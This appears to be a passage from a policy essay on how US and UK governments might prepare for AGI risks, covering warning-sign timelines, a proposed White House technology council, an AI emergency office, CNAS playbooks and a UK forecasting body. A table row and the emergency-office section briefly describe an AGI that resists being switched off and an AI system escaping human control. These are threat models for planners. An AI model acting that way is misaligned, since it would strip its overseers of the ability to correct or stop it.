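| Systemic shifts | Countries that make good use of AGI gain power over the rest | Put AGI into the armed forces quickly | Commanders rely on systems they cannot fully control |
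| Empowered nonexperts | AGI teaches people without training to make dangerous weapons | Restrict the most capable models | Allies and civilian defenders adopt AI more slowly |
| Artificial entities | An AGI acts on its own and resists attempts to switch it off | Slow development until people can control it | A less careful rival builds a decisive weapon first |
| Instability | Countries race, misjudge each other and start a conflict | Tell rivals more about American AI | The information helps them catch up |

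In a later talk to a research programme for the American military, Mitre himself stressed that progress on one problem may undermine progress on others. SMA's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025) summarises the talk.

As in the Two Moonshots exercise, much depends on whether being first would bring a lasting advantage. Mitre notes that in military history, adopting a technology well has usually mattered more than inventing it. A council that believes this has less reason to race and more time for testing. A rival's beliefs also matter, because Chinese leaders who think an American laboratory is about to produce a decisive weapon may act on that fear even if they are wrong.

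The interagency process tends to divide these problems among departments. The Pentagon thinks about wonder weapons, the health department about viruses, and State about stability. Each can write a sensible plan that makes another department's problem worse, so the deputies could ask which of the other four problems each AI paper's proposals would aggravate. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar connection on a larger scale. It argues that people can keep meaningful control over their lives alongside AI only if rival powers remain stable enough to build the necessary institutions, and that these two goals depend on each other.

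### Planning for several timelines

In 2021 the leaders of the National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI) quoted Henry Kissinger's description of a dilemma: leaders have the most freedom to act when they know least, and have often lost it by the time they know more. A council can respond by sorting its possible actions by how long they take and whether they would be useful regardless of when AGI arrives. Planning only for the most likely date would leave it unprepared if AGI came earlier.

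Suppose ministers worry about an AI agent that could do, without help, a month of a skilled hacker's work, or about 160 hours. They choose a warning sign, a model that can complete a 20-hour attack. The dangerous task is eight times as long as the warning task, so the length of task that models can manage has to double three times between them:

notice = doubling time × log₂(160 ÷ 20) = doubling time × 3

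Ministers have 12 months' notice if the length doubles every four months, and 24 months' notice if it doubles every eight. If progress stops soon after the warning, the danger does not occur.

Ministers could then plan the protection of hospitals as follows. The times are invented for the example.

| Action | Time it takes | When to start |
|---|---|---|
| List each hospital's exposed systems and the people to call | 2 months | Now |
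| Replace the oldest equipment | 18 months | Now |
| Train staff to run wards without computers | 6 months | When a model completes a 20-hour attack |
| Cut hospital networks off from the internet | 1 week | When a model completes an 80-hour attack |

The list is cheap and useful whatever happens. Replacing equipment costs much more, but it has to start before the warning, because otherwise the work would finish six months late on the fast timeline. It would also protect hospitals from ordinary criminals if AI progress stalled. Cutting off the networks would do harm every day, so it makes sense only when the danger is close. On the fast timeline, an 80-hour attack still leaves four months.

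The main weakness of such a plan is that officials may see the warning sign late. If a company used the 20-hour model internally for six months before testers saw it, the fast timeline would leave only six months, just enough to train the staff. The measurements are also poor for long tasks, so a prudent council would use more than one warning sign. Ministers should agree in advance on who declares that a model has passed the test, so that a department that dislikes the expense can't keep disputing it.

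Dangerous abilities are better warning signs than "AGI". Participants at a meeting on AGI reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) preferred to look for particular abilities, such as automating much of research and development or working alone for long periods. They disagreed widely about when AGI would arrive, but several noted that experts now expected it sooner and thought this strengthened the case for early planning. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that resilience should be a central part of a country's AI strategy. This argument supports actions like the first two in the table.

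The American government has few signs of this kind. Biden's memorandum set none in public, and passing the threshold in Trump's June order only makes a model eligible for a voluntary arrangement. In the recorded version of his Senate testimony, Mitre said he wants plans ready for particular events, such as a loss of control or a surprise Chinese lead. Most proposals for reform would make somebody responsible for writing such plans.

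### A technology council in the White House

The oldest of these proposals comes from the National Security Commission on AI. In 2021 it found that no body in the White House weighed the security, economic and scientific sides of technology together. The National Security Council handled security, the National Economic Council handled economics and the science office handled science. The commission therefore recommended a Technology Competitiveness Council, chaired by the vice-president and run day to day by an assistant to the president. The council would have written a national technology strategy and settled disputes between departments, but had no authority over companies.

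The strongest objection is duplication. Had the new council existed in 2022, it and the National Security Council would both have had a claim to the chip controls, and a department that lost in one could have tried again in the other. The commission could reply that somebody has to weigh lost sales against lost military advantage, and that without the new council only the president can do it. That answer is reasonable for slow subjects like research funding, but less so in a crisis, when officials need to know immediately which council decides.

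Neither Biden nor Trump created the council. Biden gave part of its job to the National Security Council's technology directorate, which the Trump administration closed. People close to Trump also complain about the gap that remains. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that former Trump officials founded, wants a single national security strategy for AI. Its paper *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* warns against fixating on hacking, the main subject of Trump's June order, because AI will also change weapons research, drones and biotechnology.

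### An AI emergency office

In *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), Wasil, Smith and colleagues worked through three scenarios: an AI system escapes human control, a foreign power steals a powerful model, and a public model helps people make biological weapons. They found likely failures at every stage of the government's response. Companies might not tell officials about a danger they noticed outside a formal safety test. An official who did hear of it might not know whom to tell. A senior official might not see why a model that is good at AI research threatens national security, and dismiss the report.

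The proposed office would forecast dangerous capabilities, keep in regular touch with AI companies, write emergency plans, and alert the president and the national security advisers when something went wrong. It would be modelled on the White House pandemic office, and its staff would include AI specialists, emergency planners and people from defence. The office would coordinate other agencies but could not give companies orders.

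The emergency plans are the most practical part. Each would set "red lines" that activate it, and would include a simple flowchart of what to do and the telephone numbers of people at AI companies and data centres. Regular drills would test it. Wasil and colleagues also wanted officials to interview AI companies' employees regularly, and auditors to work inside the companies, as inspectors do at nuclear power stations.

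Sceptics would object that the office would plan around an AGI that may be decades away. The office would also have an incentive to make alarming forecasts, because its budget would be harder to defend after a year without danger. Wasil and colleagues respond to the first objection that their assumptions need only be plausible, as in planning for terrorism or pandemics. Two of their three emergencies do not require AGI. To address the second objection, the office could publish numerical forecasts and let Congress count how many came true.

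Even the loss-of-control scenario has become harder to dismiss. In it, the generation of AI before the emergency speeds up a company's research two to three times, and the next generation ten times. METR estimates a speed-up of 1.3 to 3 times for Anthropic. The upper part of that range matches the scenario's earlier stage, although a jump to ten would not necessarily follow.

The government has not created the office. Michael's part of Clayton's task force is designing ways for companies to warn the government, which would help with the first failure. METR's examination of Anthropic resembled the work of an embedded auditor, but METR does not work for the government.

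### The CNAS working group and playbooks

CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) is a more detailed plan for Washington. CNAS found that Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 would improve information sharing but did not provide for rapid policy changes when a model crosses a critical threshold. New regulations typically take two to three years. CNAS notes that the length of software tasks that models could complete nearly tripled during the 180 days in which officials wrote the Action Plan.

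CNAS proposed a permanent working group on AI and national security, led jointly by the National Security Council and the science office. It would resemble the Cyber Response Group that Obama set up in 2016, which meets regularly between crises and can activate a larger operational group, as it did after the SolarWinds hack in 2020. The AI group would write policy playbooks listing the powers the government could use against each kind of danger and the officials it must notify. The group would also report regularly to Congress.

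CAISI would supply the technical judgement. CNAS wanted to make it the government's lead agency on AI risks and raise its funding from $10–20 million in fiscal 2025 to $59.2 million a year. The funding matters because industry pays far more for the same skills. The highest salary in the relevant government budget was $164,000 a year, while OpenAI offered $200,000 to $370,000 plus shares for similar work.

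By late 2026 the government had carried out only parts of the plan, and there is no evidence that it did so because of CNAS.

| CNAS recommendation | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Make CAISI the lead agency on AI risks | The NSA decides which models are covered by the June order |
| Give CAISI $59.2 million a year | It receives about $10 million |
| Create a permanent working group | Clayton leads a 120-day task force outside the council |
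| Write policy playbooks | The government has published none |
| Prepare compulsory reporting in case voluntary reporting fails | The task force is considering it |
| Discuss incident response with adversaries | Trump and Xi Jinping have agreed on an incident channel |

Duplication is less of a concern with this proposal. CNAS notes that the existing council of chief AI officers deals with the government's own use of AI. It accepts that some officials may already be writing playbooks, but says a formal process would let them see each other's work.

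A stronger objection is the risk of capture by AI companies. Officials would depend on them for information, and CNAS also wants them to help update the incident response plans. A developer is unlikely to recommend switching off its best model as the first step. Companies are already prominent in this debate. Most of the commissioners behind the Atlantic Council's *US leadership in the age of AI* (2026) work for technology businesses, including Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and Anthropic. Without their knowledge, a commission might recommend things that cannot work, but their employers also have products to sell.

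CNAS proposes that the government have its own experts and prepare in case companies stop cooperating. Lawyers reportedly advised one developer not to help the government assess chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, because doing so might expose it to lawsuits or regulation. CNAS suggested looking at the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. The law's latest authorisation lapsed in September 2025, and critics of Biden's use of it argued that it was never meant for regulating companies in peacetime.

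A compulsory system would also go against the administration's preferences. Vice-President JD Vance praised cooperation over regulation when the White House presented its accord with six companies in September 2026 (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). A smaller reform might be easier. One project in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* would add independent assessment to the secret tests in the June order and publish the criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" who get early access to models. Publishing the criteria would at least let companies that were not chosen see why.

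### A standing assessment in Britain

In April 2026 the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, criticised a different weakness in government planning. Researchers at its Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) argued that larger models alone were unlikely to produce the next breakthroughs, according to *UK urged to broaden AI strategy beyond scaling race* (Horton, 2026). They expected these to come from a mixture of techniques, including hybrid systems and specialised models, and wanted Britain to prepare for several possible futures.

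CETaS proposes a standing function for assessing where AI is going. It would mainly advise. To be useful, it would need staff who follow research outside the big American companies, and officials in the National Security Secretariat would need to read their work.

The obvious objection is that Britain already has the AI Security Institute, which publishes its own assessment of trends. Ministers evidently see forecasting as part of its job. When a parliamentarian asked in February whether the government's modelling of frontier AI risks was adequate, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, answered by describing the institute's work (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A second forecasting body could compete with the institute for the few experts, and ministers who disliked one forecast could quote the other.

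The best argument for a new body is that the institute is good at measuring existing models, but most of the important ones come from a few companies working in similar ways. A trend drawn from those models would not predict a small laboratory's discovery of a much cheaper method. Such a discovery could also weaken chip controls, which restrain a country less if it needs fewer chips. But a few more people at the institute with a duty to study unfamiliar methods may be enough, and would cost less than a new body. The government does not appear to have announced either step.
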